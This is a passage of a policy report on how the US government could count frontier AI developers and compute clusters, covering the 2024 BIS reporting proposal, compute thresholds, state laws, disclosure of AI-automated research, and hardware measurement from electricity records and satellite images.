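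If companies reported every six months and forecast six months ahead, every planned run would appear in a forecast, though sometimes only just before it began. If they reported annually with the same six-month forecast, a run planned for the second half of the reporting year could start and finish without appearing in any forecast. MIRI thought quarterly notices were about right and that reporting less often than every six months would be inadequate. It wanted BIS to adjust the interval to the usual length of large training runs, and expected that AI systems able to do AI research might make shorter intervals necessary. The Center for AI Policy also supported the quarterly schedule.

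BIS said it chose quarterly notices because the government needed "timely information on the safety and security" of large models and clusters, and because regular dates would help companies plan. It did not claim that decisions about stimulating development required quarterly figures. The trade groups had the better case on that narrower question, because agencies request money in annual budgets and a yearly count with a full-year forecast would serve them well enough. The main reason for more frequent reporting was to find out about risks in time to act.

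Some of the burden came from uncertainty about what a company had to report again. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked whether a company must keep reporting a cluster it had already reported, and CCIA proposed that the company should only have to confirm that the cluster was still running. BIS had largely accepted this in its explanation of the proposed rule, which said that a company with no changes since its last report could send a simple message saying so. But the proposed regulation itself provided a short form only for companies with no reportable activity.

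### Secrecy and storage

The Chamber and CCIA asked BIS to exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether it would. BIS had promised to treat everything as confidential under section 705 but had not mentioned the Act. An express exemption would have removed the doubt with little burden on the government.

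The proposed rule told companies to email their quarterly notices to BIS, and an intercepted notice could reveal which large models a company meant to train over the next six months. SIIA also warned against emailing an encrypted file and then emailing its password, since a thief with access to the inbox would get both. It preferred an isolated system with strict access controls, perhaps modelled on a secure portal that the government's cybersecurity agency already used for software suppliers. METR suggested that BIS publish an encryption key so that only its authorised staff could read the notices, and the Center for AI Policy recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform.

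BIS acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Some of the criticism also overstated the security risk, because the proposal specified email only for notices and for statements that a company had nothing to report, and let BIS choose how to collect the detailed answers. Supporters and critics of the rule agreed on the remedy, so this objection would have been among the easiest to address in a final version.

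They disagreed more about who should see the answers BIS received. SIIA wanted BIS to collect only what its national defence purpose strictly required. IAPS proposed that BIS pass safety and security information to other bodies, and perhaps become a clearing house for it. MIRI suggested three levels of secrecy: the strictest for details such as new training methods and the location of model weights, an intermediate level for test results that other agencies might need, and the lowest for general information that could do little harm.

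The question matters for industrial policy because BIS does not buy weapons or run the armed forces. The Center for AI Policy suggested that BIS meet regularly with the Defense Department's digital and AI office to learn which advances mattered to the military. Without an exchange like this, BIS would have known what companies were building but not what defence users lacked. It would have needed to know both to decide whether a type of model deserved support.

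Companies also had reason to wonder how the government would use their answers. On the blog Inside Government Contracts, lawyers told contractors that the survey might reveal capabilities the government was eager to buy and gaps it might help to close. The law firm Mayer Brown expected the reports to show where further licensing controls might be needed. Either expectation could have influenced a company's answers, and BIS did not say in its notice how it would separate the two uses.

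The proposed rule would also have depended heavily on each company's own account. Chaudhry proposed a confidential channel for employees to report directly to BIS, to catch misleading reports and let researchers record honest disagreements about what a test had shown. IAPS wanted a voluntary reporting channel for staff and outside parties. BIS had included neither.

### After the order's revocation

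Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The legal research group LawAI had taken the comments as a sign that a court challenge was unlikely, and expected reporting to last unless the next administration scrapped it. It had also pointed out that the rule would let BIS choose the questions and penalize companies that refused to answer, whereas the developers' voluntary commitments let companies choose what to share and when.

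It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, describes it as neither enacted nor finalised, but relies on a copy from November 2024, before Biden's order was revoked. A formal withdrawal would make little difference to companies, because a proposed rule is not binding. BIS could not simply have finalised the rule as drafted, because it had cited the order as part of the rule's legal basis and taken the four topics from it.

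There is also no clear public evidence that BIS surveyed AI developers again, or of what it did with the answers from January 2024. The revocation did not make those answers public, because they are confidential under section 705, not under the order. The companies had described their activities and plans at the start of 2024, and the duty to send updates never took effect. An official using the answers to decide on support a year or two later would have been relying on old plans in an industry that changes within months.

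The Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to authorise the reporting requirements explicitly. A statute would have survived the revocation of an executive order and removed most doubt about whether the Defense Production Act covered safety tests. METR's later recommendations for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan were more cautious. They listed compulsory reporting of large training runs among the measures the government should prepare and consider "as future circumstances may warrant".

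## Counting developers and learning their plans

To count the developers of dual-use foundation models, a government needs a test that each company either meets or fails. BIS chose training compute and proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Working out the size of a training run

A company can calculate the size of a run from four figures:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × training time in seconds

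Utilisation is the average share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves during training. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and some fail during the run.

Suppose a company trains a model on 30,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a theoretical speed of 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40% of it:

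30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 9.3 × 10^25

This run falls about 7% short of the threshold, so the company does not have to report it. If training continues for one more week, the total comes to just over 10^26 and the reporting duty applies. The duty also applies if the chips achieve 43% of their theoretical speed instead of 40%.

Officials would struggle to do this calculation without the company's help. They might learn the number of chips from sales records and the dates from news reports, but they could find the utilisation only in the company's logs. If they guessed that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, they would get a total between 7.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26, and could not tell whether the run was reportable. The uncertainty matters much less for a run ten times as large.

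To count developers from training runs, officials must also decide which runs belong to the same model and which models belong to the same company. Epoch AI counts only models that involve a new training run, not later versions made by training an existing model further. It treats the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that included every released version would count more models.

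### How many models exceed the threshold

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3 as the first model estimated to exceed 10^26 operations. Grok-3 was released in February 2025, five months after BIS published its proposal. The paper projects how many notable models will follow, based on trends in spending, hardware and the number of models released, and includes two scenarios for slower and faster growth. It counts a model as notable if it is highly cited, widely used, expensive to train, historically significant or the best of its time.

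| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 | Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | 3 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | 11 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | 56 | $1 trillion |

The number of models above a fixed threshold rises quickly even in the conservative scenario, in which only one or two developers keep investing enough to compete at the top. An official who watched only that number would think the industry was gaining competitors. The number of models close in size to the largest training run is a better guide to competition. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold each year, so after three years the largest run would be about 1% of the size of the one that had replaced it. Epoch AI warns that regulators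 using a threshold must either cope with many models or keep raising it.

There are fewer developers than large models, because each developer may train several. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, put the number of frontier labs, meaning developers of the most advanced models, at roughly five in June 2026. It thought that with so few labs, the government might assess their models faster and more independently than private assessors. Officials could also question each of these developers individually.

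Public counts depend on what companies disclose. Epoch AI compiles *Data on AI Models* from what companies and researchers publish, which can come long after training ends, so the dataset omits models that nobody has announced. Of the 70 notable models that Epoch recorded for 2023, only 44 had an estimate of training compute. Coverage is weaker for smaller models. As of May 2025, at least 324 models had probably exceeded 10^23 operations in training, but Epoch classed only 156 of them as notable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses the same data and cautions that it is not a census.

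Compulsory reports could fill some of these gaps, especially for models that companies keep private. A bipartisan House bill described in FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* would direct the Federal Trade Commission to make developers disclose the computing power used in training. The bill would exempt fully open-source models, so a count based on these disclosures would omit many of the models that smaller businesses can adapt most freely.

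### Which developers a threshold leaves out

A company can build a capable model with relatively little compute through distillation, which involves sending many questions to a stronger model and training its own model on the answers. The compute that went into the stronger model does not count towards the company's total, so a company that used 10^25 operations to copy the abilities of a much larger model would be at a tenth of the threshold. The version of New York's AI safety bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by covering a model distilled from a covered model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million.

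Better training methods also make compute thresholds less reliable. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal for federal AI law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations but calls compute "an imperfect proxy" because efficient methods may let developers match today's best models with less of it. Under the proposal, the regulator would review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

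A recent study of Anthropic by METR supports that concern. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's confidential research and unreleased models. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, METR found that the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times. But if it is roughly right, an official who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed much of the recent progress at a leading developer.

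After the initial training run, developers also spend compute on training the model further in particular skills and on letting the finished model work longer on each answer. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was getting better returns from further training than from a larger initial run. Ranking models by training compute would therefore have put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is newer and generally more capable. Compute spent on answering questions does not count as training compute, even when it improves the answers.

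Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) advised officials to identify developers instead of individual models. The abilities of current systems come from the underlying model, the software built around it and the compute available to run it. These can change while the developer stays the same. Identifying developers also suits industrial policy, because governments support organisations.

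Developers below the threshold matter more for public support than for safety oversight. The company in the example might have stopped at 9.3 × 10^25 operations because it could not afford another week of computing. A university or a start-up with an efficient method and few chips might stop short for the same reason. These organisations are plausible candidates for public money, whereas the companies that comfortably exceed 10^26 are mostly those that need it least. An official using the threshold to decide whether the country needs more developers would have details of the established ones but no information on the organisations that might join them.

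### Counting by revenue or spending

Revenue and spending are easier to check than training compute because accountants already record them, but a revenue test and a spending test cover different companies. A revenue test covers businesses that can bear the cost of reporting, but it misses a young developer that has raised a lot of money and sold little. It could also cover a large retailer that trains no models, so legislators have combined it with a compute threshold.

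Research spending is a better indicator of what a company is trying to build, but companies classify costs differently, and the same chips may train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If at least a quarter of the 2023 total went to training, a threshold of $100 million in annual training costs would have identified Anthropic as a developer more than a year before Epoch recorded any model above 10^26 operations.

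Americans for Responsible Innovation uses that $100 million figure but also requires a company to meet the compute threshold, which limits its proposal to "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers". Under that rule, Anthropic would not have been covered in 2023. Requiring both makes sense for costly safety duties, but a count meant to inform industrial policy would be better if it included companies that met either condition, since the reporting could be brief and officials know least about companies that are still growing.

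### The state laws

No federal reporting rule is in force, so the main American legal definitions of a developer are now in state law. The first of these laws was California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *California Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and More Developments* (2025), the act applies from 1 January 2026 and mainly requires large companies to report how they build safety standards into new technology.

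SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

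California requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and to tell the state's emergency services office about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and regularly send the office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Developers do not have to register, so the state learns who they are from the documents they publish and file.

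New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to register from November 2026. The final version uses the same thresholds as California for its main duties, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The register will give officials a list of names, which neither BIS nor California has published. The list will be short because the revenue threshold excludes most new companies.

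Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. Americans for Responsible Innovation counted three states by August 2026 with laws requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, and objected that none guaranteed the frameworks would be adequate. These laws are also of limited use for industrial policy, because a company can comply fully without disclosing what it charges, whether it can get enough chips or what it intends to build next.

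### What companies plan to build

Under the BIS proposal, companies would have reported their plans for the next six months. If a company said in October that it would train a model on 100,000 chips starting in January, officials could estimate the model's size from the formula above and guess that it would be ready in the spring or summer. They would also know that those chips would be unavailable to other users in the meantime. If the government was considering paying for a similar model, it could wait to see whether the company's model met the need.

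A competitor could use the same facts to bring forward its own release, and a chip supplier could use them to hold out for a higher price. Companies also have reason to fear theft. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee on a charge, still unproven, of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that, according to the criminal complaint, staff used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and dealings with the government.

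Developers also change their plans at short notice. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If a company had told BIS on 15 October that a run would start on 10 March, a six-week delay would have moved the start to 21 April, outside the six months that the October notice covered. The January notice would have corrected the record if the company had decided on the delay by then.

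Amodei's announcement came with proposals for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model and a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before it uses a powerful new model to develop a successor. Officials who received the assessments would learn about many planned training runs without asking for forecasts. They would learn less about plans that companies had dropped for lack of money, which would matter most to an official considering a subsidy.

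Investors already receive some of this information. Reuters reviewed a draft prospectus for Anthropic's planned share offering. According to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, Reuters reported that the company had committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. That is an average of nearly $52 billion a year, compared with a rate of close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026.

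A company with some $414 billion in commitments it cannot cancel will almost certainly keep buying computing power, so subsidizing those purchases would change little. The article draws a different conclusion, that such commitments give the company a strong incentive against any pause in development. The two figures do not separate training from serving customers, however, or show which models the company will build.

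Privately owned developers need not publish investor documents, and a large technology group may report its AI spending together with that of its other businesses. The legal risks of misleading investors encourage accuracy, but a company selling shares also wants its growth to look certain. BIS could use the filings to check survey answers and focus its questions on what the filings leave out.

### Disclosing how AI helps to build AI

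Forecasts of large training runs would become less informative if developers' own AI systems produced more of their progress. METR estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that AI might account for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic's staff can use unreleased models that a new entrant cannot. An official deciding whether public money could help another developer catch up would need to know how large that advantage is.

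In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The group had described in August how such disclosure could work. It modelled the scheme on the quarterly reports that listed companies file with American financial regulators and on the notices they file after major events:

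- Each covered developer would report every quarter on how far it had automated its AI research and development.
- It would file an extra report within four business days of discovering a material change.
- The reports would rely on figures that an examiner could check, such as the share of compute devoted to work that AI systems did autonomously. A developer's own estimates, such as the hours of human research that AI had replaced, would only supplement them.
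- The developer would also report how often people reviewed the AI systems' work, and whether reviewers had the time, information and authority to intervene.

The filings would be confidential, except for public summaries of the section on safety, evaluation and oversight. The government would also publish combined figures. A company could face penalties for knowingly false statements but not for a truthful disclosure. The four-day deadline would have covered the time between the quarterly notices in the BIS proposal.

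Ben Lorica, who writes about the AI industry, suggests that AI self-improvement is hard to define. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), he asks whether a company is doing it if it uses a coding agent to improve its training software, or if the agent runs experiments and picks the best results. He was discussing proposals to pause such work, where a vague definition could make a ban unenforceable. A vague definition does less harm to a reporting scheme, because a company can describe a borderline activity and let officials judge. But if two companies define the term differently, officials cannot add up or compare their figures.

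In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI voluntarily published estimates of the share of research tasks that AI agents completed on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The October share ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. METR's figure for Anthropic measures how fast the models improved. Neither figure can be converted into the other, so an official could not tell from them which company had automated more of its research. OpenAI argues that the law should require developers to track such indicators and report them publicly.

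Companies will leave information they consider sensitive out of public reports. Anthropic gave METR access to its confidential research but redacted the analysis of what might slow further progress, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That analysis would interest an industrial policy official most, because if progress depended mainly on computing power, for example, a government could offer smaller developers access to it. A confidential filing would be more likely to include such details.

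The government would also need staff able to interpret what developers report. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, an August 2026 report from the think tank Institute for Progress, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It also recommends a law requiring transparency about the risks of automated research.

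The Trump administration is considering mandatory reports on a narrower subject, incidents in which AI systems cause harm. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the proposal is before the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, at the start of February 2027. Clayton has said that he wants the government to be informed of each step developers take without holding them back. That could include their plans, but the reporting process he has described covers harm that has already happened or may be about to.

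## Measuring computing hardware

Officials can check a developer's computing hardware more easily than its training plans because hardware is physical, expensive and hard to move. A developer can change its plans overnight, and officials would then have to rely on its word for the new ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares hardware with the other inputs to AI models, which are data, algorithms and skilled people, and rates it the easiest for outsiders to detect, measure and deny access to. Training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that needs permits, cooling and a large supply of electricity. An inspector can count the chips and look up their speed, but has no equally simple way to compare the skills of two research teams.

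Hardware limits the size of the model that an organisation can train in a given time, but it does not show whether the organisation has the people, data or money to train one, or wants to. Finding a data centre also does not reveal which models run there. To learn that, officials would need the owner to monitor and report its customers' work, which the same paper warns would raise privacy concerns.

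Even simple hardware monitoring depends on technical details. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that hardware-based policies tend to assume that monitoring is feasible without demonstrating it. BIS had to decide what counts as a cluster and how to measure its speed, and its 2024 proposal left parts of both questions open.

### The cluster threshold in chips

The speed threshold for a reportable cluster, as BIS set it out in the Federal Register, was a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second "for AI training, without sparsity". Sparsity is a chip's ability to skip multiplications by zero. Nvidia normally advertises speeds with sparsity, which doubles the figure, so officials would have to halve it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* does this for Nvidia's H100 chip and arrives at 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers. The threshold therefore works out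 as:

10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 chips

Newer chips are faster, so a company would need fewer of them. If a chip ran at twice the H100's speed, about 25,000 would be enough. To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI converts each site's capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same capacity.

Judging by Epoch AI's figures for the five largest sites, a cluster of this size needs roughly 41 to 64 megawatts (MW) of IT power (the power for the computing equipment alone). Epoch AI assumes a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the cluster would cost between $1.6 billion and $2.4 billion, which few universities or start-ups could afford.

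The cluster would need about 12 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and about five weeks at one-third utilisation. The largest sites could complete the run much faster. The table uses Epoch AI's published estimates as of 30 November 2026 and assumes that each site works as one cluster at one-third utilisation.

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the threshold | Time for 10^26 operations |
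|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 29 | 1.2 days |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 20 | 1.7 days |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 16 | 2.1 days |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 15 | 2.3 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 15 | 2.3 days |

The assumption that a site works as one cluster may be wrong, because Epoch AI groups buildings that share an owner or operator and are usually less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. Its images and permits rarely show how fast the machines can exchange data, which BIS would have asked about.

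Sites also grow quickly. In September 2024, when BIS published its proposal, the largest site that Epoch AI tracks was Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, about twice the threshold. The size of the largest site has doubled roughly every seven months since. Epoch AI's estimates can also change sharply within days. On 27 November 2026, it put Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, and three days later its figure was a third higher. A government that relied on an annual survey would often have figures that were too low by half or more.

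### Where the threshold fails

**Number formats.** A chip calculates faster but less precisely when it stores each number in fewer bits. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. BIS did not specify a format, so the owner of a cluster could have argued for the 16-bit figure, which would have raised the threshold from 50,500 H100s to about 101,000. Colossus 1, the largest known site at the time, would then have fallen just below the threshold. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers, which makes 50,500 the more natural threshold, but BIS would have needed to specify that format.

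**Networks.** A cluster's machines also had to be connected at more than 300 gigabits a second, but BIS did not specify whether this applied to each link or to all of a machine's links combined. A machine with eight 200-gigabit links would fail on the first reading and pass on the second. BIS also referred to "networking" in its explanation but to "data center networking" in the regulation. A fast link between two data centres some distance apart would meet the first description but might not meet the second.

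**Training across several sites.** This wording matters because a company might divide its training among several sites. Suppose it has three, each with 20,000 H100s, joined by links slower than the threshold. Together they could perform almost 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second, but none would be reportable as a cluster. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unanswered how efficiently developers can train models on many small clusters and how anyone could detect that they were doing so. The company would still have had to report a training run above 10^26 operations, so officials would have learned about the model but might have underestimated the hardware used to train it.

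Even without dividing its training, a company could exceed the training threshold on a cluster too small to report. For example, 25,000 H100s at one-third utilisation would perform 10^26 operations in ten weeks. A list of reportable clusters would therefore omit some organisations that could train reportable models.

**Rented capacity.** The proposed duty to report a cluster fell on its owner, but often a different company trains models on it. Oracle owns the Abilene site that OpenAI uses, and Amazon owns the New Carlisle site that Anthropic uses. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. A count of owners at these sites would include Oracle but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

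Renting also changes what governments need to know for industrial policy. If leading developers can work on hardware they do not own, a new developer might too, provided an owner has spare capacity at a price the newcomer can afford. BIS had not listed spare capacity or rental prices among its topics.

**Running models.** BIS's phrase "for AI training" described how to measure a cluster's speed, not how its owner used it. A company that used 60,000 H100s only to answer customers' questions would have had to report them. As Epoch AI notes in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), an operator can also run many jobs at once or divide a site among several users. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* asks whether anyone can reliably distinguish between training, running a model and non-AI work, for instance from patterns in processor use. Until someone can, officials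 who add up all reportable clusters will overestimate how much hardware is available to train new models.

### Chip sales and cloud customers

Officials could count chips when companies sell them, before they reach a data centre. This is practical because so few companies supply the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at over 90%, and notes that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A compulsory survey of a few chip designers could identify most buyers. It would reveal less about companies that design chips for their own data centres, as Google and Amazon do, unless BIS also asked them for production figures.

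BIS already learns of some sales from applications for the export licences that sellers need to send advanced chips to certain destinations. The applications show the intended buyer and destination, but they don't cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the largest known sites are. This makes them more useful for judging foreign developers' hardware than for deciding whether American developers need help.

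BIS took a similar approach to cloud companies, which rent out computing power. In January 2024 it proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. These reports would address part of the rental problem, because providers would have to name the companies using their chips. But the proposal covered only foreign customers, so officials would not have learned which American start-ups were renting hardware or whether they could get enough of it.

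### Electricity records

A cluster at the threshold uses enough power for a utility to notice. Governments have found it easier to ask about electricity than about AI, and they ask mainly because data centres may strain the grid. The Department of Energy's *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (December 2024) forecast that data centres' energy use in the United States would double or triple by 2028.

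The federal energy statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), had no comprehensive measurements to support such forecasts. In March 2026 it launched pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA 2026). It identified 196 companies and asked each about at least one data centre, including its electricity use, cooling and servers. EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren that companies could decline because the approval it was using required answers to be voluntary. It told Warren and Senator Josh Hawley that it planned a compulsory survey after the pilots, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

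EIA proposed that survey on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover data centres designed for at least 1 MW of IT equipment, with about 1,400 responses a year. Each response would take about 8.7 hours, compared with at least 333 hours a year for each company under the BIS rule. EIA would start in 2027, ask about the previous year and publish only combined figures. In its notice, EIA did not list the questions or say whether companies would have to answer.

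EIA may be cautious partly because of an earlier survey attempt. In 2024 it used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, who also run large data centres. Laila Kearney, a journalist, reported that the survey stopped after two mining companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive. EIA has since published its plans for comment before surveying, as BIS did with its AI rule.

Congress and the energy regulators are also adding to the data that must be reported. According to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report by 商傳媒, Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would require the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, which utilities already file each year. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a requirement for utilities to list customers that use 50 MW or more in a register of large loads, including in PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and 12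 other states. A cluster at the BIS threshold could use more or less than 50 MW.

Texas has gone further than any federal agency. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals for large new data centres until state officials had audited them. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, then sent a survey of more than 250 questions to 461 projects requesting at least 25 MW each. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) describes sections on financial assistance, ownership and the reasons for building, as well as power and water. Ed Hirs, an energy specialist at the University of Houston, called the survey "very, very intrusive" and thought it might deter some developers. But the answers would help officials decide whether to subsidise a project.

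KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects had answered ERCOT's survey by early December. Developers had ignored an earlier state survey about water, so the pause on approvals probably had more effect than the duty to answer. Only six projects had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers, partly because companies did not want to reveal exact locations. The survey also covers projects that may never be built. By late July, large users had requested 474 gigawatts from the Texas grid, more than five times its record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centres.

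Electricity is an unreliable measure of computing power. The New Carlisle data centre has 26% more IT power than Abilene but about 20% less computing capacity, because its chips do less work per watt. Electricity use alone also cannot distinguish an AI cluster from an ordinary cloud data centre. A Harvard-led study of 403 very large American data centres found that their average capacity was 39.9 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 terawatts of electricity*. A reportable AI cluster would need about that much power or somewhat more.

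The Harvard-led figures are themselves estimates. The researchers multiplied each site's capacity by the hours in a year and an assumed rate of use, which gave 82 terawatt-hours for the 12 months to April 2025, with a range of 68 to 99. TechRadar's *So much for green AI* notes that the total leaves out sites that generate their own power from gas off the grid. Utility records would have the same gap, but EIA's proposed survey would go directly to data centres and could cover all their power.

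### Estimates from satellite images and permits

Outsiders can estimate a site's computing capacity without its owner's help. Epoch AI's researchers find sites through news reports, company statements and satellite images, and recognise AI data centres by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. They then work in three steps:

1. **Cooling.** They count the cooling units or fans and estimate how much heat these can remove. Nearly all the power that chips use becomes heat, so this gives an estimate of IT power.
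2. **Chips.** If they do not know which chips a site uses, they infer the type from what its owner bought about three months before the site opened.
3. **Capacity.** They divide the IT power by the power that each chip and its share of the other equipment needs, and multiply the number of chips by the speed of each.

They check the result against other evidence where they can. Air-quality permits, for example, often list the number and size of a site's diesel generators. For Abilene, estimates of each building's total power from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

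Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. That is precise enough for the largest sites, such as Colossus 2, which would be far above the BIS threshold even if its true power were half the estimate. Sites near the threshold are harder to classify, because one estimated at 50 MW could have anywhere from 36 to 70 MW and might or might not be reportable. Misreading the images can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for one building, which was implausible for its size. Some Amazon data centres have no visible cooling fans, although each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

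Independent analysts also disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reported that Epoch AI listed New Carlisle as the first site to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Epoch AI publishes its method, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and does not publish it. An official would therefore find it hard to settle the difference.

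Incomplete coverage is the more serious weakness for industrial policy. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The database generally includes a site only if it will have about 100 MW of IT power when complete, roughly twice what a cluster at the BIS threshold needs, so a new developer with its first reportable cluster could easily be missing.

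Satellite images allow longer forecasts than the BIS scheme, in which companies would have forecast only six months ahead. Epoch AI can follow a site from when the land is cleared, and its projections extend two or three years. It expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to reach about 2,263 MW in 2028, which would make it the largest site Epoch AI tracks. An official planning a public computing centre could use such projections to estimate how much private capacity would exist when the centre opened. But construction can be delayed, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of the Wisconsin site in January 2025.

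### What the government can compel

| Source | Must companies answer? | Coverage | Error | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS cluster reports | Yes, if BIS had finished the rule | American clusters above 10^20 operations a second | Depends on owners' figures | Proposed September 2024, never in force |
| Export licences | Yes, to export | Chips bound for destinations that need a licence | Depends on applicants' statements | Continuous |
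| Cloud customer checks | Yes, under the proposal | Foreign customers of American providers | Depends on customers' identity documents | Proposed January 2024 |
| EIA pilots | No | 196 companies in three areas | No results published by late November | Began March 2026 |
| EIA annual survey | Not stated | About 1,400 responses, sites of 1 MW or more | Unknown until it runs | Planned for 2027 |
| Texas survey | Yes, with unclear penalties | 461 projects of 25 MW or more, 95% answered | Companies certify their own answers | Answers due October 2026 |
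| Harvard-led study | Not a survey | 403 very large sites | 68 to 99 terawatt-hours around an estimate of 82 | Year to April 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Not a survey | 46% of world AI capacity (30% to 79%) | Within a factor of 1.4 for 80% of power estimates | December 2026 |

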